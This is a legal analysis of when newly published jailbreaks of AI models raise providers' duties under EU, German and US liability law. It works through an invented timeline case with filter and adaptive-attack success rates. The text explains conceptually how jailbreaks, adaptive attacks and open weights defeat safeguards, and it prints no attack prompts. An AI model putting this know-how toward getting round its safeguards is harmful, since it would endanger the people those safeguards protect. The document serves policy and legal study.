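# The legal "state of the art" standard and newly published attacks on AI models

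## What "state of the art" means in law and what a jailbreak is

Lawmakers use the phrase "state of the art" to tie a legal duty to the level technology has reached at a given time, without naming any particular technology. European laws on data protection, network security and product liability contain this phrase or a similar one, as does the code of practice for general-purpose AI models that the European Union issued in July 2025. Its exact meaning varies by law. The phrase is especially hard to apply to AI because the level of protection around AI models changes so quickly. Researchers regularly publish new jailbreaks, which are inputs, or series of inputs, that make an AI model produce what its safeguards should prevent, so a safeguard that works today may fail within months.

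It is unsettled whether such a publication changes what the law requires, how soon, and who decides, and several bodies of law point to different answers. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. The legal baseline is the level of protection below which a provider breaks a duty or becomes liable for harm.

### Jailbreaks and the defences against them

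A company that releases a chatbot usually wants it to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or for another customer's personal data. A jailbreak is an input that gets the chatbot to answer such a request anyway. The attacker can send it as text, or sometimes as images or sound, through the same channel as every other user, without breaking into the provider's computers or altering the model. Jailbreaks are a type of adversarial attack, an older and broader category that *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) treats as a matter of cybersecurity. The paper describes an adversary modifying an input to change a model's output, often so slightly that a human overseer would miss the change. By 2013 researchers had shown that small changes to an image's pixels could make a model misclassify it.

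A single jailbreak is often short-lived, because a provider that has seen the exact text can block it. An attack class, which is a family of jailbreaks that work for the same underlying reason, lasts longer. Similarly, antivirus programs can learn to recognise one malicious file, but other files can exploit the same flaw until someone repairs the vulnerable program. Publishing an attack class is closer to publishing the flaw than the file. Anyone who understands why the attacks work can write new prompts that appear on no blocklist, and the same weakness may exist in several companies' models because the companies train them in similar ways. It is more reasonable to reproach a provider for leaving a known weakness alone than for failing to foresee a particular prompt.

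Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate, the share of test attempts that get past the safeguards. Rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on which requests the testers chose, how they judged the answers and how many tries they allowed. They depend even more on whether the attackers knew what defence they faced. In an adaptive attack, the attackers use that knowledge to redesign their method, and a defence that stops every attack known when it is released may do much worse against an adaptive one.

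Providers have four main kinds of defence. The most basic is to train the model itself to refuse. The developer shows it many harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until refusal becomes the likely response. This protection is part of the model, so it remains in place wherever the model runs. But training only changes how likely a refusal is. It gives no guarantee for inputs unlike the training examples, and new classes of attack tend to use such inputs. Too much refusal training also makes a model refuse harmless questions. Fixing a weakness requires more training and then new tests.

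Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check the user's input before the main model answers or check the answer before the user sees it. A provider can add or replace one without retraining the main model, sometimes within days. Filters use computing power on every request and make mistakes. A stricter filter stops more attacks but also turns away more innocent users, and technical facts don't determine how strict it should be.

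With account monitoring, the provider examines what a user does across many requests. Someone who tries dozens of variants of the same forbidden question leaves a pattern that no single message reveals, and the provider can then suspend the account. By then, the model may already have given the harmful answer, and the provider has to inspect its customers' conversations to find the pattern. Restricted access limits who can use a model, or some especially dangerous ability of it, for instance to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. This reduces the number of possible attackers, but it also prevents everyone outside the permitted group from using the model or that ability.

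The last three defences require the provider to run the model on its own computers or otherwise control access to it. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can run a copy without the company's filters or monitoring. The only defence left is the model's training to refuse, which further training can weaken.

Courts have had little to measure such defences against. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) considers a drone that causes damage after an attacker fools its image-recognition system, and asks whether the manufacturer was negligent if the system was state of the art. The paper could not answer the question because there was no established standard or industry-wide practice for protecting against such attacks. Providers now have recognisable defences to point to, but the legal standard is still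 uncertain. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) observes that several central provisions of the EU's code require signatories to meet the state of the art. Yet neither the code nor the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, specifies how to decide which measures qualify or when to update that list of measures.

### Why laws refer to the state of the art, and to what effect

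The usual explanation for such open wording is that technology develops faster than legislation. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) says that, for this reason, referring to the state of the art has worked better in many fields than fixing technical requirements in a statute. It adds that the right measures vary with the case, so no complete and general description is possible. In *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art' in the Context of IT Security*, Schmitz similarly says that a provision requiring a set level of technology would soon be out of date. The AI Act takes a related approach to high-risk systems. As Nolte and colleagues explain, it sets "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to standards. Under all of these methods, whoever applies the law must still work out what a company actually has to do.

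Laws use the phrase "state of the art" in three ways. Some use it to set a level that a company must reach. Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023), in a guideline for the German IT security association TeleTrusT, read the German statute on critical infrastructure as requiring operators of power, water or telecommunications systems to maintain at least a level of IT security that corresponds to the state of the art. A company that falls short of the required level breaches such a rule even if no one has been harmed. Elsewhere, the same guideline refers to a duty to comply with the state of the art "or at least consider" it. A duty to consider is much weaker than a duty to comply, and the two are commonly confused.

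In the phrase's second use, the state of the art is one of several factors that an organisation has a duty to consider. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations that process personal data to take account of the state of the art when they choose protective measures, along with the cost of the measures, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the risk to the people concerned. Schmitz insists that even here the state of the art is objective and does not vary with a company's means. Cost is considered afterwards, as a possible reason for falling short. A company may therefore lawfully go without a state-of-the-art defence because the risk is slight and the expense heavy. The company must keep reviewing that decision, since the article on data protection by design applies both when the company chooses its means of processing and throughout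 the processing.

In product liability, the phrase, or a similar one, describes a defence for producers. Under the EU directive of 1985, a producer escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge when the product entered circulation could not have revealed the defect (lawyers call this the development risk defence). This test depends on whether the defect was discoverable, regardless of whether anyone had a remedy. Publishing an attack without a countermeasure can therefore have quite different effects under different laws, because it adds to knowledge of defects in AI models but not to the measures a provider could install.

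### The three levels of German engineering law

Even where the law clearly requires protection, someone has to decide how advanced that protection must be. German law has the most developed vocabulary for this, which came from a dispute about a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The appeal court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought that parliament had to set more concrete criteria, given what was at stake with plutonium, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. That court upheld the statute in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978, BVerfGE 49, 89). In its reasoning, the court distinguished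 three ways a law can refer to technology.

When a law refers to the generally accepted rules of technology, an authority or a judge needs only to find out the majority opinion among practitioners. This test is easy to apply, but the court noted that it lags behind technical development. Schmitz traces the test to building law and adds that a technical standard, such as a German DIN norm, counts as evidence of these rules until someone shows otherwise. A measure at this level has proved itself in practice but need not be the best available.

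The state of the art (*Stand der Technik*) is one step higher. A measure can qualify without being generally recognized or confirmed in practice, which keeps the law closer to the latest technical developments. This makes the task harder for authorities and courts, which can no longer rely on the majority view and must establish and assess the technical facts themselves.

The highest level is the state of science and technology, which the Atomic Energy Act uses. Ernst Benda, then president of the Constitutional Court, quoted the decisive German passage in a lecture printed in Benda, Joschek and colleagues' *Technische Risiken und Recht* (1981). The operator must take whatever precautions the newest scientific findings show to be necessary, and if nobody can yet build them, the authority must refuse the licence. Applied to AI, such a rule would keep a model off the market as long as a sufficiently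 serious attack had no remedy. The GDPR and the EU's code instead use the wording of the middle level.

The legal scholar Lukes later criticised the courts, as Benda reported, for reducing this test to the state of science alone and equating that with the state of human knowledge. Benda added that on the basis of human knowledge one can make safety demands as strict as one likes, including demands no one could meet. The Kalkar decision had already limited such demands by adopting the legal scholar Breuer's standard of practical reason, so even the strictest of the three levels does not require perfect safety. An authority may grant a licence once science and technology make damage practically impossible, and everyone has to bear the remaining uncertainty, because it comes from the limits of human knowledge. The acceptable probability of an accident also falls as the possible harm grows. The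 formula is sensible, but Benda conceded that it draws no sharp line, since someone must still make a value judgement about which risks are tolerable.

A legal standard that changes without new legislation raises a serious constitutional objection. In a democracy, parliament must take the essential decisions, and a law must be precise enough for people to know what it demands. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted both principles and found that the Act satisfied them, because parliament had itself decided to permit nuclear energy and had fixed the requirements for a licence precisely enough. The court gave practical reasons for letting parliament leave the safety measures open. Rigid rules, if anyone could write them at all, would hold back technical development and, with it, adequate protection of people's rights, which the court called a "regression at the expense of safety". A statute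 open to future knowledge gives what the court called a dynamic protection of fundamental rights. The court accepted some legal uncertainty where parliament could otherwise pass only unworkable rules or none. It also thought the executive better equipped than parliament to keep reassessing risks and adjusting safety measures. It acknowledged that authorities, and courts in a dispute, therefore have to make up the "regulatory deficit" that the legislature leaves.

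In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the compulsory storage of telecommunications data. According to the German Law Archive's translation, it required the legislature to provide for a security standard that follows the discussion among specialists and constantly absorbs new knowledge. Kalkar had allowed such a standard, and the court now made it an obligation in this one sensitive field. In its 2021 climate decision, the court refused to accept dynamic protection as an argument against legislation. It reasoned that climate policy had to make further developments possible in the first place, rather than keep pace with them. The Kalkar argument is therefore strongest where technology is already changing and the law has to follow, which fairly describes jailbreaks.

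A German judgment on a nuclear statute does not bind a court that interprets EU law. Schmitz argues that such a court can still use the three levels because they do not depend on any particular technology. BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, finds the same three basic types in EU, Swiss, German and Austrian law. But sources differ on where each level lies. The Swiss opinion's middle level is a scientifically developed technique that businesses can use on economically acceptable terms. Bartels and colleagues define the state of the art as the best-performing security measure on the market, and say a measure normally reaches that level when it goes on sale. The EU's code, as Eder and colleagues quote it, refers to the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology", and the mention of research brings the phrase somewhat closer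 to the German top level.

Bartels and colleagues also describe a life cycle for protective measures. A measure begins as new research, becomes state of the art when it enters the market, joins the generally accepted rules as its use spreads, and drops out once experts lose confidence in it. Encryption products and firewalls can take years to go through these stages. A filter against jailbreaks might go from new research to doubtful within a few months, too quickly for practitioners to form a settled opinion of it.

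### The example case

The following case and all its figures are invented so that the competing legal views can be applied to the same facts.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers publish a paper on a new attack class. It succeeds in 80% of attempts on several providers' models. |
| 14 | Provider A adds a filter that cuts the attack's success to 5%. The filter costs 10% more computing and wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests. |
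| 60 | Outsiders replicate the filter's result. |
| 75 | An adaptive attack succeeds in 30% of attempts against the filter. |
| 120 | Someone uses the original attack on provider B, which has changed nothing. A person suffers an injury, and a customer's personal data are exposed. |
| 400 | Official guidance lists the filter. |
| 900 | A technical standard requires the filter. |

The percentages describe single attempts, and attackers can usually try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker using the original attack against the new filter would need fourteen tries for a better-than-even chance of success (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). With the adaptive attack of day 75, the attacker would need only two (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, because some requests fail however often they are repeated, but the arithmetic shows how much protection the filter offers and how much of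 it the adaptive attack removes. It also shows why account monitoring matters, since fourteen attempts are easier to notice than two. The filter blocks some legitimate use as well, and a provider that handles ten million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 50,000 of them.

Provider B was harmed by the original attack, and the adaptive attack of day 75 played no part. Provider A's filter had cut the original attack's success rate to 5%. By the time of the harm, provider B had had the published paper for 120 days, news of a working defence for at most 106, and an independent confirmation for 60. No authority had recommended the filter by then, and no standard mentioned it. From which day, if any, was provider B below the legal baseline?

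## The view that publication of an attack raises the baseline: EU product liability

The earliest plausible date for raising the baseline is day 0, when the researchers publish their paper. The best support for this date is EU product liability law, which makes a producer pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if the producer was not at fault. The injured person must prove only the damage, the defect and the link between them. A court applying such a law decides who bears a loss and need not ask whether an authority had recommended provider A's filter. A company selling a product with a published weakness can insure itself or withdraw the product, while the person who gets hurt has probably never heard of the paper.

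### The knowledge that counts against a producer

The development risk defence limits this liability, so the case for day 0 depends on how narrow the defence is. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces the defence to the scandal over thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. In 1976 the European Commission proposed making producers liable even for defects that nobody could have detected at the time of sale. The Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, warned in 1979 that insurance against such risks would be expensive and could hold back innovation. The 1985 directive was a compromise that gave producers the defence but let each member state abolish it.

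The leading judgment on the defence's meaning is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British statute excused a producer if nobody could have expected a maker of similar products to discover the defect. The Commission objected that this turned liability without fault back into liability for negligence. It lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply the statute in that way, but the judgment settled most of what the defence means. The defence depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time the product entered circulation, not on the industry's practices and safety standards, and the law presumes that the producer had that knowledge. An AI provider therefore cannot plead that its competitors also had no protection against an attack.

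The Court added that the knowledge must have been accessible, and left national courts to interpret this requirement. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, had compared an American university researcher who publishes in an international English-language journal with an academic in Manchuria who publishes in a local Chinese journal that never leaves the region. Mr Justice Burton later quoted this example in the High Court of Justice's judgment in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001). Tesauro thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of the Manchurian study. He proposed counting whatever circulates in the scientific community, taking into account its real opportunities to spread. But he thought that even one isolated opinion within that community that a product may be dangerous is enough, because the risk is then foreseeable and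 the manufacturer can do more research or buy insurance.

A preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, easily passes this test if it is in English and on a public server. Peer review can hardly be required when a single isolated opinion suffices. Some preprints are wrong, but a mistaken one creates no liability, because providers are liable only if the defect turns out to be real and injures someone.

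Forum posts are less certain to count. By Tesauro's criteria, a post on an open English-language forum that security researchers follow would probably count, while a message in a small private chat group probably would not. A post that shows an attack working should not also have to explain why it works, since the defence concerns only whether someone could discover that the defect existed. Dates may cause more trouble, because people can edit or delete posts. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The development risks defence*, remarks that it can be very difficult to capture the state of knowledge at a given time. Language matters less than it did in 1997. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation has made ignorance of foreign research difficult to plead, and a company that sells language models would have an especially weak excuse for missing a paper because it was in Chinese.

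Burton thought unpublished research kept in a company's own laboratory was a better example of inaccessible knowledge than the Manchurian journal. If so, an attack that one provider's testers discover and keep secret doesn't count against its competitors. It is less clear whether the attack counts against the provider that found it, because the test doesn't depend on what a particular producer knew. But a court would surely be reluctant to accept a company's argument that no one could have discovered a defect already described in its own files.

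### Known dangers that nobody could avoid

In the example case, the danger is public from day 0 but has no remedy until day 14. Courts have considered similar gaps, mostly in cases about blood, and disagree about whether the defence covers them.

*A and Others* concerned 114 people who caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products in Britain from March 1988 onwards. Routine screening began only in September 1991. The blood authorities argued that the public could expect no more than all reasonable precautions. Failing that, they relied on the development risk defence, because they could not tell which bags of blood were infected. Burton rejected both arguments. He held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, regardless of what the authorities could have done about the infection. He also held that the defence covers unknown risks. Once accessible information reveals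 a risk, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, even if it cannot find the defect in any particular item. Burton applied this rule to a health service that had to supply blood, so it is easier to apply to a company that could suspend a chatbot.

Burton also decided what would follow if he was wrong about the law. According to the summary in the law report, *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), he found that the infection could be discovered in individual donations from 1 March 1990. His strict reading of the defence therefore mattered most to patients infected in the two years before that date.

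Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 1995. A mineral water bottle exploded because of a hairline crack that seven inspections at the factory had missed. The court accepted that the crack was undetectable but refused the defence, because people had long known that reusable bottles of fizzy drinks could explode.

An Amsterdam court reached the opposite result in February 1999, in *Scholten v Sanquin*, which some writers call the *Hartman* case. A heart patient had received blood from a donor infected with HIV so recently that no available test could detect it. The blood foundation put the chance of this at one in a million. The court found the blood defective because the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV, but it dismissed the claim under the development risk defence because screening could not in practice have revealed the infection. The British Institute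 of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) calls this result wrong in its case note *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*. It argues that the defence depends on whether anyone could have known of the risk, not whether anyone could have avoided it. Burton also doubted whether the parties had argued the point.

The stricter reading is better because it fits the 1985 directive's test of discoverability and the European Court's refusal to consider industry practice. But it is not settled law across the EU. The European Court did not have to decide about unavoidable risks in 1997, and no higher court reviewed the ruling by Burton, a judge of first instance. The British government chose not to seek leave to appeal, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001), although an appeal might have clarified the future liability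 of health service bodies.

### How much anyone knows about the next jailbreak

Everybody in the field knows that someone will find another jailbreak, but not what form it will take. Whether that amounts to a known defect depends on how broadly a court describes the defect. If the court describes it as openness to jailbreaks in general, the defence was already lost for every current model before day 0, so the new paper changes nothing. If the court treats each attack class as a separate defect, the defence for that class ends when someone publishes it. A provider would prefer a still narrower description, under which each new prompt is a new defect and the defence almost never ends.

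The narrowest description is hard to defend. The German bottler could not avoid liability by arguing that the particular crack was new, and a provider that has read about an attack class is in much the same position when someone uses a differently worded prompt of the same class.

The blood litigation gives considerable support to the broadest description. From the 1970s, well before anyone had identified the virus, doctors knew that transfusions could transmit a hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B. Burton held that the existence of the defect was a generic matter, and not knowing the virus did not help the blood authorities. A provider waiting for the next jailbreak likewise knows that its safeguards will sometimes fail, but not how. Izquierdo Grau argues similarly that the unpredictability of AI is a risk implicit in any product that contains it, and so cannot be an unknown risk.

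Yet the defence would then almost never apply to language models, and in 2024 the EU legislature kept it for all products, including software. Burton himself accepted that a problem could qualify for the defence once, before anyone knew of it. An attack through a channel that nobody had thought to test might be such a problem. If the defect is described by attack class, the defence can cover that case but is no longer available once a paper has shown the weakness. This is also the only one of the three descriptions under which publication itself ends the defence, so the day 0 view depends on it. No court has yet chosen among the descriptions in a case about an AI model.

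### Why the relevant date keeps moving

Under the 1985 directive, the relevant knowledge is what existed when the product entered circulation, so a provider that launched its model a month before the paper could keep the defence for as long as people used the model. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) changes this for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adapt their national laws. Older products stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified, including through a software update, in which case they count as new products. A filter that only makes a model safer would probably not count as a substantial modification, since a modification is normally substantial only if it creates a hazard, increases one or changes the nature of one.

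The new directive ends a long debate by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It treats AI providers as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

Article 11 keeps the development risk defence but extends the relevant time. The manufacturer must show that the defect was undiscoverable when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Control includes the ability to supply updates. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can update it at any time, so each new publication adds to the knowledge that counts against the provider. The preamble mentions only the period of control when it explains the purpose of the defence, which makes it harder for a provider to argue that "or" lets it choose the launch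 date.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect lies in software under the manufacturer's control, or in the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. According to the preamble, however, the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. A provider therefore breaks no rule of product liability law by leaving a jailbreak unrepaired. Product liability raises the legal baseline only by making the provider pay compensation if someone is hurt and the other conditions are met.

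For a model whose weights anyone can download, the relevant date may stop moving on the day of release. The provider cannot update the copies that other people run, and the preamble excludes liability for missing updates where supplying or installing them is beyond the manufacturer's control, for example because the owner doesn't install one. But control, as defined, depends only on whether the manufacturer can supply updates, and a company can always publish improved weights. If it has never done so, it can hardly blame users for failing to install them. The text supports either conclusion. Fixing the date at release would, oddly, give the provider more protection for having released the model in the form that is hardest to defend against attacks. A business that builds the weights into its own product would at least be a manufacturer in its own right, and its relevant date would keep moving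 while it controls that product.

### Whether a model that can be jailbroken is defective at all

All this matters only if the claimant first proves that the model is defective. Izquierdo Grau likewise points out that without a defect, the producer is not liable and needs no defence. This is a serious objection to the day 0 view. If the public is entitled to expect only that a chatbot resists most attacks, a provider may win without using the defence, and one more published attack may not affect the result.

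Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including those the article lists, such as the product's reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to continue learning, relevant safety and cybersecurity requirements, and when the product left the manufacturer's control. The preamble adds that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. This helps a claimant if a jailbreak is a matter of cybersecurity, as Nolte and colleagues hold. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm's is, the court also considers any failure to prevent it. A company that sells a jailbreak filter as a separate product may therefore face a stricter test than the provider of the model the filter protects.

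The blood cases help claimants less with proving a defect than with defeating the defence. Burton classed the infected bags as non-standard products because they differed from the blood that the service meant to supply, which made it straightforward to find a defect. A model that can be jailbroken is usually the same for every customer, which makes it a standard product. Burton expected the inquiry to be harder for standard products. The court would compare the product with others on the market and consider its price, but would still disregard what the producer could have done differently. That last restriction is in doubt, because in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) another High Court judge held that a court may consider whether a risk was avoidable when it decides whether a product is defective.

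A claimant can cite provider A's filter when comparing the product with its competitors, but the filter alone would not prove a defect. Under Article 7, a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better product or an update exists. The claimant would need further facts, such as the 80% success rate, the gravity of the harm the safeguards were supposed to prevent, or what the provider had told the public about those safeguards. Izquierdo Grau believes that the public's safety expectations of AI products are particularly high. Other scholars he cites would drop the expectations test and ask whether an alternative design at reasonable cost would have prevented the harm.

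Reports of jailbreaks take away the development risk defence, but they may also help the provider by lowering the safety that people are entitled to expect. Burton allowed that a risk might be acceptable if the public fully knew and accepted it, as it does with alcohol. He found no such acceptance in the blood case, because doctors knew about hepatitis but patients did not. Many chatbot users have now heard that the safeguards can fail, but that does not mean they accept being injured as a result, and the victim of a jailbreak may be a bystander who has never used the product. A provider cannot solve the problem with a notice on its website either, because under the preamble a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

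Providers can also argue that a jailbreak is deliberate abuse, not the reasonably foreseeable use by which the law judges safety. According to the preamble, such use includes only misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Article 13 weakens this argument because it does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act contributes to the damage, and the preamble gives the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example. This rule would have little point if malicious use always took a product outside the law's protection. But it applies only to a product that is already defective, so it doesn't prove the defect. If the injured person carried out the jailbreak, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

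The other argument is that a chatbot's answer is information, which the preamble says is not a product. This argument should fail where a jailbroken model deletes someone's files or operates a device, because the damage then comes from running the software. It is much more plausible where the model only explains how to do something and a person does it.

### What the law compensates, and where member states can differ

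Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless it is used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. A privacy violation or a purely financial loss is not enough for a claim by itself. The preamble distinguishes data leaks from the destruction of data and leaves compensation for leaks to data protection law. Product liability therefore does not cover many jailbreaks that matter to businesses, such as one that extracts customer records, however well known the attack was.

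Member states may offer more or less protection than the directive only where it allows them to, as it does for the development risk defence. Izquierdo Grau reports that Spain had excluded the defence for medicines and food, and France and Germany for blood and pharmaceutical products. *Comparison of civil liability for defective products* describes the German rule for licensed medicines as a separate regime of strict liability without the defence. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have ended such exceptions, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping them.

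Under Article 18, a state can retain an existing exception by notifying the Commission by 9 December 2026. It can also introduce a new exception for a specific category of products, provided the exception is justified by a public interest and goes no further than necessary. For a new exception, the state must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion, which is not binding. A state could use this power to abolish the defence for AI models, and the date an attack was published would then no longer matter to the defence in that country. Izquierdo Grau considers this option essential for AI but expects it to produce unequal treatment between countries.

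National law still governs claims based on fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier to prove and withdrew it in 2025. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal, and supporters have called for its revival. Reviving it could help people whose losses the product liability directive doesn't cover. It would not settle when a careful provider must respond to a new attack, because the proposal dealt mainly with evidence and left the standard of care largely to other laws.

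### The example case under this view

If provider B launched its model before day 0 and the person injured on day 120 can prove a defect, the development risk defence may still be available, depending on how the court describes the defect, which directive applies and how provider B supplies the model.

| The defect is | 1985 directive | 2024 directive, hosted model | 2024 directive, weights released before day 0 |
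|---|---|---|---|
| openness to jailbreaks in general | No defence | No defence | No defence |
| this attack class | Defence available | No defence from day 0 | Defence available if control ended on release |
| this particular prompt | Defence available | Defence available if the wording was new | Defence available |

If provider B hosts the model and the 2024 directive applies, it has no development risk defence on day 120 unless the court accepts the narrowest description. It could not have used the defence on day 1 either, even though no filter existed anywhere. The German scholar von Westphalen, in a handbook that Burton quotes, accepts that, as a consequence, a producer must in extreme cases stop making an insufficiently safe product. For a hosted model, that would mean suspending the service or the affected function until a remedy exists, or paying for any injuries in the meantime.

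The day 14 filter and its replication on day 60 don't affect the defence. They may help the injured person prove the defect, since they show that a comparable product was considerably safer on day 120, but they cannot prove it alone. The attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what provider B owes for the injury. The customer has to rely on the GDPR for the exposed personal data.

Provider A could also be liable under this view. If someone used the adaptive attack published on day 75 to cause an injury on day 80, provider A would have no development risk defence, even though it had been the first to respond and had only five days to read the new research. It would have to argue that a model with its filter was as safe as the public was entitled to expect.

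## The view that a feasible safer design must exist first: American and German design-defect law

Provider A's position on day 80 is the best argument for a later date than day 0. Nothing in the timeline suggests that anyone had a remedy for the adaptive attack by then. If provider A's product was legally deficient that day, the company could have complied only by switching the model off. Its competitors would have had to do the same whenever researchers published an attack that nobody could yet stop, and everyone who used the models for harmless purposes would have lost them. Making providers pay damages instead would make them insurers against crimes they could not prevent. On this view, a provider that knows of an attack need not do the impossible, so the baseline rises only when a workable defence exists.

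American and German courts have developed this view in the law on design defects. A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so it affects every copy, as a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks usually does.

### The reasonable alternative design

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises that law in Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on product liability, published in 1998, treats a design as defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have removed or reduced the foreseeable risks, and if the product is not reasonably safe without it. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that an injured person must therefore prove that a feasible alternative would have prevented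 the accident.

In the example case, the paper published on day 0 makes the risk foreseeable but contains no safer design. Provider A's filter, ready on day 14, is such a design. The alternative need not already be on the market, because under the Restatement's commentary a plaintiff can rely on expert testimony that the manufacturer could practically have adopted a design, even if the expert has built no prototype. A person injured on day 10 could thus argue that a competent provider would already have had a filter, though the fourteen days provider A needed would weaken that argument.

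Some states depart from section 2(b) and let a jury weigh a product's risks against its benefits without requiring an alternative design. In California, where the largest group of suits against an AI provider is pending, the state's supreme court gave claimants a choice in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). They can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The feasibility of a safer design still matters under the second option, but the provider has to produce the evidence.

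### Custom, technology and knowledge

American manufacturers often plead that their product matched the state of the art. According to the Restatement's commentary, courts have used that phrase to mean the custom of the industry, the safest technology in commercial use, or the limits of scientific knowledge, and the commentary calls the resulting confusion unfortunate. Provider B met the custom of the industry if most of its competitors also had no filter on day 120, but it had been behind the best technology in use since day 14 and behind the best knowledge of the danger since day 0.

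Ausness's *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* begins with the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which had no seats or seat belts and which he calls a "flying deathtrap". Under section 2(b), anyone who called it defective would have had to compare it with a safer flying machine of the same period.

The leading authority against relying on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, still held the tugs unseaworthy. He reasoned that an adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Hand wrote that courts must ultimately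 decide what is required. The decision helps a claimant against provider B, which ignored a filter that a competitor was already using. It does not support day 0, because Hand's reasoning depended on radios being available.

### New Jersey's retreat from liability for the unknowable

New Jersey made a well-known change of course on the third sense of the phrase, the limits of knowledge. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), workers who had handled asbestos, some since the 1930s, sued companies that had sold it without warnings. The companies replied that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. The New Jersey Supreme Court assumed this was true but still rejected the defence, reasoning that strict liability concerns the product's safety rather than the manufacturer's fault. It also held that manufacturers and their customers could bear the cost better than sick workers,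 and it doubted that a jury could work out what scientists might have discovered in a given year.

Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court decided *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), in which the claimant had grey teeth after taking an antibiotic as a small child. This time the court held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers it knew of, or should have known of from reasonably available information. It remarked that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". The court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. Asbestos companies in New Jersey still could not use the state-of-the-art defence, as a federal judge confirmed in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (D.N.J. 1986).

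*Feldman* set a strict standard. A manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its field, keep up with research and sometimes run its own tests, and it must prove that the information was unavailable. The drug company had proposed a warning to the federal regulator in November 1962 but did not add one for this drug until December 1963, when the regulator approved it. The court found that the company knew enough to warn doctors by November 1962, and noted that the regulations had not prevented an earlier warning. A court could reach a similar conclusion about an AI provider that waits for the official guidance on day 400.

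Both cases concerned warnings, which a company can nearly always give once it knows of a danger, so neither decides whether a safer design must exist. In a footnote to *Beshada*, the court expressly left open whether the defence applies to missing safety devices, which are more like a jailbreak filter than warnings are. A published attack is knowable, so provider B would lose the argument about knowledge under either decision, as it would under the European test. Its better argument is that no feasible fix existed. New Jersey's legislature accepted that argument in a 1987 statute, which is reproduced in New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-4*, a model jury instruction. Under the statute, a manufacturer is not liable for a design if no "practical and technically feasible" alternative existed when the product left its control. An alternative counts only if it could have prevented the harm and still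 let the product do most of what people reasonably expect of it. A filter that refuses 0.5% of harmless requests probably leaves a chatbot's function intact. Switching the model off does not, and disabling one risky feature may or may not.

### Weighing the filter's cost against the harm

A filter may exist and still not be worth using. Judge Hand gave the classic test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. When the dispute is about one precaution, only the loss it would have prevented counts.

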